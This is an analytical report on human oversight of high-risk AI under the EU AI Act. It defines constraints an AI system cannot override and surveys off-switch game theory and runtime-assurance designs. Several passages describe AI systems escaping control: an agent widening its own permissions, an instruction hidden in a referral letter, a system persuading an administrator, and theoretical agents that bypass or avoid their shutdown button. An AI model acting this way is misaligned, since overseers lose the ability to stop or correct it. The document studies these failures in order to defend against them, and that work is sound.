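# Human oversight of high-risk AI: constraints the system cannot override and the training of overseers

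## What the law requires, and of whom

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning people to monitor the system while it runs and to intervene to reduce the risks of its use. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires this oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Most of the requirements are in Article 14, on how organisations must design these systems, and Article 26, on how organisations must use them. Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, goes further than these articles by addressing constraints that the system itself cannot override.

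Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses software that ranks arriving patients by urgency. The company that developed the software and sells it under its own name is the provider. The hospital, which uses the software under its own authority, is the deployer. On every shift the hospital assigns a senior nurse to watch the rankings and change the order where it looks wrong. She is the overseer, this report's shorter term for the Act's "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".

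One organisation can hold two of these roles. Under the definitions on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* page, an organisation is also a provider if it has a system developed for it and puts that system into service under its own name. A hospital that commissions its own ranking software therefore takes on both sets of duties.

### Which systems the duties cover

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first is under product law, if the system is a safety component of a product covered by the EU legislation listed in Annex I of the Act, or is itself such a product, provided that a third party has to assess the product before sale. The second is through its use. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including employment, essential services, policing and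 justice, and point 5(d) covers the triage of emergency patients, so the hospital's software is high-risk because of its use. The software may well be a medical device too, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a lawyers' note of 20 November 2026, names medical devices among the Annex I products. In that case it is high-risk on both grounds.

In the European Commission's reading, the software is still high-risk even if it only advises and the nurse decides. The classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and having a person in the process does not change that purpose. The provider must provide for human oversight because the system is high-risk, so that oversight cannot also be a reason to classify it as not high-risk.

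Article 6(3) offers one narrow exemption, which a provider can use for an Annex III system that meets at least one of four conditions and does not profile people. The European Commission accepts that the type and degree of human involvement may matter here, but only as evidence that the system performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment, or improves something a person has already finished. Software that ranks patients by urgency fits these descriptions badly because it does much of the assessing itself. The Commission also rules out an exemption based only on an added requirement for human involvement. Splitting the software into modules that look harmless individually does not help, because the Commission treats modules that jointly influence a decision about a person as a single system. It extends this approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by using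 tools.

The draft also covers general-purpose systems such as chatbots. If a chatbot's maker presents it as suitable for almost any use, and high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable, the European Commission will take those uses to be part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service doesn't change this if the maker's examples and marketing promote them. But if the maker has clearly and consistently excluded triage, and a hospital's emergency department sets the chatbot up to rank patients anyway, the hospital has changed the intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties.

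The Commission published the draft guidelines for comment on 19 May 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, and *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, both report that the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 after a month's extension and that the Commission meant to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by October 2026. The passage on human involvement could still change, but it follows so directly from the structure of Article 6 that a reversal would be surprising.

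### What the provider owes

Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out the provider's duties. Under its first paragraph, the provider must design and build the system, including its user interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies in particular to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Oversight is therefore not a substitute for meeting those requirements, which include accuracy and data quality.

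The third paragraph requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and its context of use. The provider may use "either one or both" of two types of measure. The provider builds the first type into the system before sale, "when technically feasible". It identifies the second type before sale and leaves the deployer to carry it out. In the hospital, a screen that shows why the software ranked a patient low would be the first type, and an instruction that a nurse must look at every low-ranked patient within half an hour would be the second.

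Under the fourth paragraph the provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions. If the software is unreliable on small children, the nurse has to be in a position to know that.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants.
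- Interpret the output correctly. "Priority 2" could express a predicted risk of death, or a tolerable waiting time, and she needs to know which.
- Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state, meaning a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. For ranking software a blank screen at two in the morning is probably not a safe state. The department still needs an order in which to see people.

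The provider must make these things possible, but that does not mean the nurse will do them. The requirement on automation bias is especially modest, because the provider has to enable her only to *remain aware* of the tendency, not to resist it. A provider could read that as a call for a warning in the manual. But the word "effectively" in the first paragraph covers the arrangement as a whole, so an authority could argue that a warning nobody acts on does not make oversight effective. The text alone does not settle which of them is right.

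### What the deployer owes

Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties as a deployer. Its most important requirement, quoted here from the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is that deployers assign human oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The paragraph does not specify hours of training, a qualification or a ratio of overseers to cases, and the next paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the measures the provider has indicated. It is therefore up to the hospital to judge first what "necessary" means in an emergency department, and up to an authority or a court to judge later.

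The hospital must also use and monitor the software according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that the software may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on the market). After a serious incident, it must tell the provider at once, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must keep any system-generated logs under its control, generally for at least six months. Because the software falls under Annex III and helps make decisions about people, the hospital must tell patients that it is using the software on them.

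Articles 14 and 26(2) place duties on the provider and the hospital, but none on the nurse. The provider must supply the means to understand and stop the software, and the hospital must give the nurse the training, support and authority to use them. Each organisation may leave responsibility to the other. A provider can write "a trained clinician must review every ranking" into its instructions and leave the hospital to find the clinicians, while the hospital can point out that it followed those instructions. But the two duties are separate, so neither organisation meets its own by pointing to the other's. A hospital that assigns the task to someone without the authority to change a ranking breaches Article 26(2), however good the interface is.

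### The constraint in the recital

Under Recital 73, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and responds to the human operator. They should also guarantee that overseers have the competence, training and authority for their role. Article 26(2) repeats the requirement about overseers almost word for word and adds support to the list. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions constraints that the system cannot override. The closest provision in the binding text is Article 14(3)(a), which covers measures that the provider builds into the system when technically feasible.

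The difference matters because recitals are not legally binding. In *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989) the Court of Justice held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998) it held that the preamble of an EU act has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) it added that a preamble cannot justify reading those provisions in a way that clearly contradicts their wording.

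So no authority could penalise a provider for breaching recital 73, but it could allege a breach of Article 14 and cite the recital in support. That argument has some merit. A constraint that the system cannot override is one way to build an oversight measure into it, so the wording of Article 14(3)(a) allows a reading that includes such constraints. The stop procedure also supports the argument, because an overseer would not have the ability described in Article 14(4)(e) if the system could keep running despite its stop button. Arguably, then, the binding text already contains at least one such constraint for every system where a stop is appropriate.

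The provider can reply that the nurse's power to change the order is enough, because Article 14(3) allows "either one or both" types of measure and the recital applies only where appropriate. This is fairly convincing for software that only advises, because nothing happens to a patient until a person acts on the ranking. The argument gets weaker as the system does more on its own. If the software also assigned beds and called treatment teams, its rankings would take effect before the nurse had looked at them. Relying on her alone would then be hard to defend, since the measures must be commensurate with the system's level of autonomy. No court has decided the point, because the duty does not apply yet.

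"Where appropriate" and "when technically feasible" are different tests, though people confuse them. A rule, enforced outside the ranking model, that patients without a pulse must be at the top of the list would be both appropriate and feasible. A rule that no patient who is about to deteriorate may be ranked low would also be appropriate, but enforcing it would require knowing who is about to deteriorate, which is what the hospital bought the software to estimate. Other constraints are easy to build but inappropriate, such as a fixed cap on the number of patients in the top category, since after a train crash more patients may belong there than the cap allows.

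### When the duties begin to apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Parliament and Council moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in the technical standards and in member states' work to set up the authorities. They did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready, so Legal 500 concludes that companies should not plan on a further extension.

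Articles 14 and 26 are therefore enacted law but do not yet apply. A hospital that gave the overseer's job to an untrained clerk in November 2026 would not infringe Article 26(2), though it might infringe other law. The related duty in Article 4 to support the AI literacy of staff already applies, but the same regulation softened it.

Even after December 2027 the duties will miss many systems. The Act will reach a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the European Parliament and Council made clear that this goes by type and model. If the provider lawfully sells one copy of its ranking software in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting Article 14. For systems intended for public authorities there is a backstop: providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A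 public hospital that counts as an authority would come under that rule, and a private clinic with the same software might never have to comply. (The Commission's draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems. They predate the amendment.)

If the ranking software is both an Annex III system and a medical device, the amended Act requires the provider to follow the conformity assessment procedure in the device legislation. The Act has no special rule for the starting date in such cases. On the plain wording, the earlier date should apply because the software is still an Annex III system, but a provider would probably contest that.

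Two further changes affect Annex I products only. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt acts that specify where product legislation already gives equal or better protection, and in those cases it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. That range includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so for a medical device, the provider's oversight duty could shrink in favour of device law while the hospital would keep its full duty to assign competent people. The second change concerns machinery. The European Parliament and Council exempted machines from the direct application of most of the Act and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. The Commission must carry over the section that contains Article 14 but is not required to carry over Article 26. For an AI system that acts as a safety component in an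 industrial robot, nothing therefore guarantees a replacement for the AI Act's requirement of competent, trained and authorised overseers.

### The draft standard on human oversight

Words like "effectively" and "commensurate" are too vague to guide an engineer much, and the EU usually addresses this with technical standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, including human oversight. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and a second one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service last updated on 21 October 2026.

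The standard on oversight is a draft, numbered prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a proposal. The German standards institute DIN published its edition on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October 2026. DIN sells the text and provides only the table of contents for free, in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), so what follows is based on clause headings.

Clause 5, the core of the draft, first ties oversight to risk management, with subclauses on risk scenarios, the time available to react, overload and conflict, and the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The last of these suggests that the drafters had in mind systems that act faster than a person can. The clause then sorts oversight measures into three categories: review after the fact, intervention when an alert sounds, and continuous monitoring. The nurse who glances at every ranking is monitoring continuously,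 while a consultant who goes through last week's rankings on a Monday is reviewing after the fact. A further clause covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer and has a subclause on "limitations on residual risk". If the content matches the heading, that subclause would limit how much risk a provider can pass on to the hospital through instructions, which Article 14(3) does not do explicitly.

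The later clauses follow the five abilities of Article 14(4) fairly closely, with subclauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for the transition to a safe state. The drafters seem to have gone beyond the Act on automation bias, since they include a subclause on testing for it alongside "awareness". The headings cover little of the recital's other theme, and none mentions constraints that the system cannot override. The closest is "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which belongs to the special rules for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match. Competency requirements for reviewers also appear only there, although another subclause concerns training material for overseers in general. The clauses themselves may contain more than their titles indicate.

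In October 2026 CEN and CENELEC published the first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, while the others were still in development. prEN 18229-3 is therefore still a draft, and a provider that follows it gains guidance but no legal advantage. According to the European Commission's answers on standardisation, a standard must pass two more stages after publication before it gives providers that advantage. The Commission reviews whether the standard reflects the law and, if satisfied, has a reference to it printed in the EU's Official Journal. A system that complies with the standard then has a presumption of conformity. If the provider of the ranking software had followed the standard, an authority that believed the software did not allow effective oversight would have to prove it. Otherwise, the provider would have to show that it had complied with the Act.

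The presumption would apply only to the requirements the standard covers, which an annex to the standard must list. It would be of little use to the hospital. DIN describes the draft as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which in most cases means providers. A certificate of compliance for the ranking software would not be evidence that the night-shift nurse had the training to question the software or the authority to change its ranking.

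## What makes a constraint one that the system cannot override

Recital 73 calls for operational constraints that the system itself cannot override, but the AI Act does not define them. Researchers who have translated the Act's articles into engineering terms have not defined them either. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and derives 40 sources of risk from them. Nine of these trace back to Article 14, including automation bias and a missing stop function, but none covers a system that overrides its constraints. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists seven checks for human oversight, such as whether a person can take control at any time and whether the logs would reveal tampering. None of them tests whether the system can override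 a constraint. Both papers are based on the binding articles rather than the recital, which explains the omission, but a provider that wants to build such a constraint still needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded.

### The definition

A constraint divides the actions a system might take into permitted and forbidden ones. Call the permitted set P. Call the system's output o, and let E(o) be the action that takes effect once the output has gone through whatever stands between the system and the world. The constraint is non-overridable if

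E(o) is in P for every possible output o.

"Possible" includes outputs that training has made extremely unlikely. The weaker claim that E(o) is in P for 99.99% of the outputs seen in testing describes how the system tends to behave, and it can stop being true when the inputs change or the provider updates the model. The claim about every possible output is about the parts around the system. One way to check it is to imagine replacing the system with an adversary who knows the whole installation but can act only through the system's channels. If the adversary cannot cause a forbidden action, the constraint is non-overridable.

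Suppose an emergency department requires patients without a pulse to be at the top of its list. A small program receives the ranking model's list, moves those patients to the top and only then shows the list to the nurse. The nurse will see a list that satisfies the rule whatever order the model produces.

This works under two conditions. First, every action must pass through the enforcing component. If the software also sends its ranking straight to the consultants' phones, a list with a pulseless patient in tenth place can reach them uncorrected. Second, the system must be unable to alter the component or the data on which it relies. Even if every list passes through the component, software that can edit the file containing the rule can delete the rule with one output and do what it prohibited with the next. And if the component reads who has a pulse from a field that the ranking model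 fills in, the model can defeat the rule without editing it.

Both conditions are necessary, and the component must also apply the rule correctly. It needs a permitted list to show when it rejects a bad one, so that the nurse is not left with a blank screen.

Computer security researchers reached much the same conditions half a century ago. The idea of a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every access to a computer's files and devices, goes back to a report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). NIST, the American standards agency, still draws on that report in its entry *general reference monitor concept*, which describes the "necessary and sufficient properties" of any mechanism that enforces a constraint. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, gives three of them. The mechanism must be tamperproof,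 the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Size affects whether anyone can know that a constraint holds, though not directly whether it does hold. Nobody can read a neural network the way they can read twenty lines of code that re-sort a list.

### Instructions, training, filters and permissions

Suppose the next version of the hospital's software can also assign beds and order tests, and the hospital wants it never to discharge a patient. The hospital could try to ensure this in at least four ways.

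The easiest constraint to add is a written instruction. If the software contains a language model, someone can add the sentence "Never discharge a patient" to the text the model receives. But if the model outputs a discharge order anyway, nothing stops it from reaching the hospital's records. The instruction makes a discharge less likely, perhaps much less likely, but a discharge is still possible, so the instruction does not meet the definition of a constraint the system cannot override.

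The provider could instead train the model on many examples in which it declines to discharge anyone. The resulting disposition is probably sturdier than an instruction, because it doesn't depend on one sentence in the input. The structure is the same, though. A language model gives practically every string of text some probability, and training shifts those probabilities without normally bringing any of them to zero. (A model built without any output that could mean "discharge" is a different matter. There the limit comes from its construction and not from what it has learned.)

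A separate learned filter looks more promising, but it too only lowers the probability that the software discharges a patient. The hospital passes each proposed action to a second model, which blocks anything it classifies as a discharge. This can meet both conditions, since every action may pass through the filter and the first model may have no means of altering it. However, the filter learned to recognise discharges from examples and will get some of them wrong. It might let through a "transfer to home care", for example. Because the software's output is the filter's input, a system that tries many variations may come across one that gets past.

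The hospital has to define the permitted set independently of the component that enforces it. No action the filter rejects ever takes effect, so if the permitted set were whatever the filter accepts, the filter would enforce it without exception. But by that standard, a filter that accepted everything would qualify too.

The remaining option is to run the software under a database account that has no right to record a discharge, so that the database refuses any attempt to do so. This meets the definition as long as the software cannot obtain another account. A physical limit, such as a valve that cannot open beyond a certain point, also meets it. Permissions and hardware can still fail. A valve that breaks from wear is a reliability problem, because the system's output did not cause the failure. But if a particular command triggers a database bug that lets a discharge through, the system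 was always able to override the constraint.

Instructions and training are still useful. No permission can express the rule about patients who are about to deteriorate, so the provider has to rely mostly on training to prevent that harm. It seems sensible to use permissions and hardware for the few limits that people can state exactly, and the other methods for the rest. But a provider that has only written an instruction, trained a disposition or added a learned filter should not claim that the system cannot override the limit.

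### Defeat by the system and removal by people

The recital covers only cases where the system itself overrides a constraint. If a nurse switches the pulse rule off, a hospital administrator widens the software's permissions, or a thief with the administrator's password deletes them, a person has removed the constraint, so the recital does not apply.

The restriction makes sense because the same sentence of the recital also requires the system to be responsive to the human operator, and a limit that nobody could lift would fit badly with that. If a sensor falls off and the pulse rule sends a healthy patient to the top of the list, the nurse should be able to move him down again. Who may lift a limit, and with what safeguards, is a separate design decision. The Act deals with attackers under cybersecurity in Article 15, from which Schnitzer and colleagues derive risks such as data poisoning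 and adversarial input.

The distinction is less obvious when an attack works through the system. For example, someone might hide a sentence in a referral letter to make the software try to discharge the patient. An outsider caused the attempt, but it reaches the database as an output of the software. The definition covers every possible output regardless of its cause, so a non-overridable constraint must withstand this attack. It must also hold when a user persuades a chatbot to ignore its instructions. The provider cannot excuse a failure by blaming the user, because a constraint that fails when someone finds the right words does not hold for every output.

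A harder case is a system that persuades an administrator to widen its permissions. Formally, a person has removed the constraint, because the system could not have done it alone, but that classification is uncomfortable when the system supplied both the request and the reasons for it. It is probably safer to treat the administrator as part of the enforcing component and ask whether the system's output could mislead them, which it usually could.

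### Five hard cases

Suppose software sets the rate of an infusion pump, and the pump's own controller rejects any rate above 7 mg an hour. The software cannot override this constraint, because the number is fixed and the software has no way to change the controller. If the hospital instead wants a cap that depends on body weight, say 0.1 mg per kilogram per hour, the controller needs the patient's weight. For a 70 kg patient the cap is still 7 mg an hour, but if the software supplies the weight, it can double the cap by reporting 140 kg. The weight therefore has to come from a scale or a nurse, by a route the software cannot write to. If the pump lets a nurse confirm a higher dose, the constraint still satisfies the recital, provided that the software cannot send the confirmation itself.

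A credit-scoring system that only gives advice leaves little to constrain, because its one action is to show a number to a loan officer. The system could not override a rule that the number must lie between 0 and 100, but such a rule would be nearly pointless. The lender could withhold the applicant's nationality, and no output from the system could bring that field back. However, the system might still infer nationality from names and postcodes, so the constraint would not stop it from discriminating. The lender could also block every refusal until an officer has entered a decision, which is worth doing but limits the lender's other software more than the scoring system. These examples support the case for leaving purely advisory systems without a built-in constraint. But if officers accept every score, the system in effect decides, and no limit on its actions changes this.

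The third case is a gate that withholds an output until a person has reviewed it. If the system cannot record the approval itself, it cannot override the rule that nothing leaves without approval. The gate does not guarantee that nothing harmful leaves, because the reviewer, like the learned filter, will approve some harmful outputs by mistake. The system also writes what the reviewer reads, including any explanation of why the output is right. For biometric matches that two people must confirm, the recital, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that automatic logging of the two verifications could be sufficient. A log is not a constraint, however, because it only shows afterwards whether anyone checked, while a gate stops the action if nobody did.

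Suppose a company allows an AI agent to read invoices but not to pay them, and gives it an administrator's account, which can change the agent's own permissions, because that was quicker to set up. The ban on payments fails the definition from the first day, even if the agent never changes the settings, because a constraint fails if any sequence of steps open to the agent ends with wider permissions. This includes indirect routes. The agent might create a second account, find a password in a file, edit a script that runs with higher rights at the next restart, or pass the task to another agent that is allowed to pay. The remedy is to separate the right to act from the right to grant rights, and to leave the agent no path to an account that can grant them.

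Finally, a system can reach a forbidden result through permitted steps. Suppose a payment agent may transfer at most €1,000 at a time and makes fifty transfers of €1,000 to the same recipient. Every transfer complies with the cap, but if the company wanted to prevent a payment of €50,000, it never enforced that constraint. The enforcing component would have to check the whole history of transfers, for instance by keeping its own running total. A runtime monitor, a separate component that checks each proposed action before it takes effect, can do this.

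A running total works because the forbidden result is a sum that the component can compute. Many forbidden results cannot be computed this way. Hospital software that is barred from discharging patients could still keep a patient at the bottom of the list until he gives up and goes home. To prevent this, the component would have to predict when a patient will leave and stop the software before the outcome becomes unavoidable. Such predictions are sometimes wrong, so the protection again becomes probabilistic. Constraints that can hold for every output are therefore mostly narrower than the harms people want to prevent, and a claim that a system "cannot" do something should state exactly which actions it covers.

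### Why a system might act against a limit

The definition doesn't depend on the system's motives. A forbidden output can come from a bug, a misread input or a planted instruction, and these are probably the main concerns for software that ranks or scores people. A system that chooses its actions to reach a goal can also get round a limit or an off switch because doing so is part of the best plan for reaching that goal, even if nobody gave the system an instinct for self-preservation. Researchers often quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to make this point.

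*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) models the conditions under which a system would leave its off switch enabled. A robot that is considering an action can take it at once, bypassing the human, propose it and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's objective is the human's benefit, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to her. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the game describes any situation in which a system can defer a decision to a person.

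Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts without a check, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring is better by 4, the expected loss that the human prevents.

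Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. Let U be the value of the action to the human and π(U) the probability that she allows it. The robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

that is, the expected value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative. If the human always judges rightly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

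The result holds only if the human's decision carries information. If a coin toss decided whether to switch the system off, deferring in the example would be worth half of 2, which is less than acting. Similarly, a conventional system takes its objective as given, so being switched off gives it no information about what it should have been doing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also traces the incentive to avoid a human veto to the system treating its goal as settled and human intervention as mere interference.

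### When the human errs or the system is certain

Real overseers make mistakes. If the human in the example misjudges each kind of action with probability e, deferring to her is worth 6 − 10e. That is 5 at an error rate of 10% and 2 at 40%, the same as the robot acting alone. Above 40%, a robot that maximises her benefit will bypass her.

The robot's confidence matters as well. The table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −10 and varies the probability that the action is good.

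| Probability that the action is good | Acting without a check | Deferring, human never errs | Deferring, human errs 10% of the time | Deferring, human errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

With these symmetric payoffs, deferring beats acting only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. A robot that is 99% sure gains nothing by consulting a person who errs 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that a robot that is completely sure has no reason to defer to a human who ever errs. A constraint matters most in this case, because people most need to stop a system that is certain and mistaken.

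Wängberg and colleagues allow the two kinds of mistake to occur at different rates. If the human blocks a share d of bad actions and a share f of good ones, deferring in the original example is worth 2 + 4d − 6f. Deferring to a person who approves everything (d = f = 0) is worth 2, the same as having no overseer. A person who blocks a quarter of all actions at random lowers the value to 1.5. So the robot has a reason to defer only if the human can tell good actions from bad ones.

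Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed, more generously, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They also accept that deference is sometimes wrong. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Overconfident systems are difficult to correct, but designers cannot simply make systems as uncertain as possible, because a system with too little confidence is of little use. This loss grows with the number of actions the system has to choose from.

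### What critics of the model reply

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that the proof needs a system that maximises expected value, is certain to update its beliefs correctly and reads people's preferences without error. He illustrates the effect of small errors with an assistant that is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is accurate. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, for example because she lies or the assistant mishears her, the assistant does better to book without asking.

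Neth grants that it can be rational for a system that knows better to ignore a mistaken human, but only if the system's initial beliefs about her preferences are reasonable. The off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify those preferences exactly. If deference depends on the system's initial beliefs about them, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. This seems to be a serious objection to relying on uncertainty alone, though it does not affect the theorem itself.

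Private information weakens the result even if the human never errs. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an assistant has code to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. If the assistant always asks before running the code, their average payoff is at most 1. If it asks only about the newer type of code and runs the older type without asking, because a mismatch there does little damage, the average rises to 7/4. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person. The paper also shows that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often. Overseers of high-risk systems rarely see everything the system has processed, so their situation is closer to this game than to the original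 one.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that, when the human is only partly rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences, though uncertainty is not sufficient. *The shutdown problem* (2024) adds three theorems, which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. All these results concern idealised agents. Neth notes that nothing in the architecture of current AI models obviously corresponds to such decision rules, so the theorems do not show how often a deployed system will act against its limits.

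*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes the criticism most relevant to recital 73 by considering what happens if the programmers make a mistake. In its example, there is a 10% chance that the system's reward function contains a sign error that makes it mistake a loss of 50 for a large gain. The system does not account for this possibility, so a faulty system calculates that the human is wrong and ignores the instruction to shut down. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of all cases, which makes the expected value of the game negative whatever the human does.

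Carey then hard-coded the shutdown, so that the system stops on instruction whatever it has calculated. The human could now achieve an expected value of 0.9. But when he gave the system a path that avoided the state in which the button worked, a faulty system took that path and the expected value was negative again. Rewarding the system for shutting down did not solve the problem either. With a large reward, it stopped even when it was working properly, and with a reward that only made up for what it lost by stopping, a trivial gain was enough to make it avoid the button.

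He concluded that safety should rest on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works, rather than on the designers having got the system's entire model of human preferences right. But even such a module, whether it enforces a dose cap or the stop function in Article 14(4)(e), is not enough if the system can act without going through it, as the path around the button shows.

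## How such constraints are built, and how they fail

Carey concludes that safety should rest on one small, verified module. Control engineers have taken a similar approach since the 1990s, leaving the complicated controller unverified and placing a much simpler component between it and the machine.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers call the method runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. An untrusted controller does the real work and may be a neural network that nobody can verify. A backup controller does one simple thing, such as braking, and engineers verify it in advance. A runtime monitor watches the machine and each proposed command, and a switching rule settles which controller's command takes effect.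 Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out a cycle that repeats, in one of their examples, ten times a second:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates what state the machine would be in one step later if it carried out that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
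4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup's command replaces it.

Suppose the machine starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup can keep it safe. A command that passes the check leads to another recoverable state. When a command fails the check, the backup takes over while it can still keep the machine safe. The machine therefore stays in recoverable states whatever the untrusted controller proposes, as the definition of a non-overridable constraint requires. Engineers can replace the controller without repeating the verification, because the argument does not depend on how the controller works.

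The monitor has to check whether the machine can still recover, not whether harm has already occurred. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor has to switch to the backup earlier, at the edge of what *Certified Control* (2021) calls the recovery region. Engineers can calculate this region in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre at every step. A region calculated in advance is often smaller than it needs to be, so the backup interrupts too often. Simulation works better for complicated machines, but its predictions get less reliable the further ahead they reach.

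The controller must also be unable to tamper with the monitor or the backup. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that puts both on a dedicated processor, separate from the complex controller's. The paper uses Simplex to protect a machine after malware has infected its main controller. It also mentions earlier uses of Simplex in pacemakers and avionics.

In the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision system, the untrusted controller is the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. Even a constraint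 that no controller can defeat protects nobody if people remove it because it gets in their way, and a pilot in one study had warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore wanted it to act only after an alert pilot would have pulled up. From test flights, they set this point at 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still clear the ground.

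### What a proof covers

A vehicle is 40 m from an obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping from a speed of v m/s takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, so the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop in time is √(2 × 5 × 40) = 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. A monitor given the distance can enforce this cap and lower it as the obstacle gets closer.

Real brakes act after a delay. If half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the braking, the vehicle travels 0.5v metres before it starts to slow. The cap must then satisfy 0.5v + v²/10 = 40, which gives about 17.7 m/s. At the old cap of 20 m/s, the vehicle would need 50 m to stop.

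Now it rains, and the wet road halves the braking deceleration to 2.5 m/s². From 17.7 m/s the vehicle needs about 9 m for the delay and another 62 m to brake, about 71 m in all, so it hits the obstacle at roughly 12.5 m/s, or 45 km/h. The monitor ordered it to brake when its designers had calculated it should, and the vehicle was within its cap at that moment. The cap then fell faster than the vehicle could slow down, but the brakes were already fully on, so the monitor had no stronger command to give. The proof no longer applied because its assumption about the road was false. As Hobbs and colleagues put it, guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

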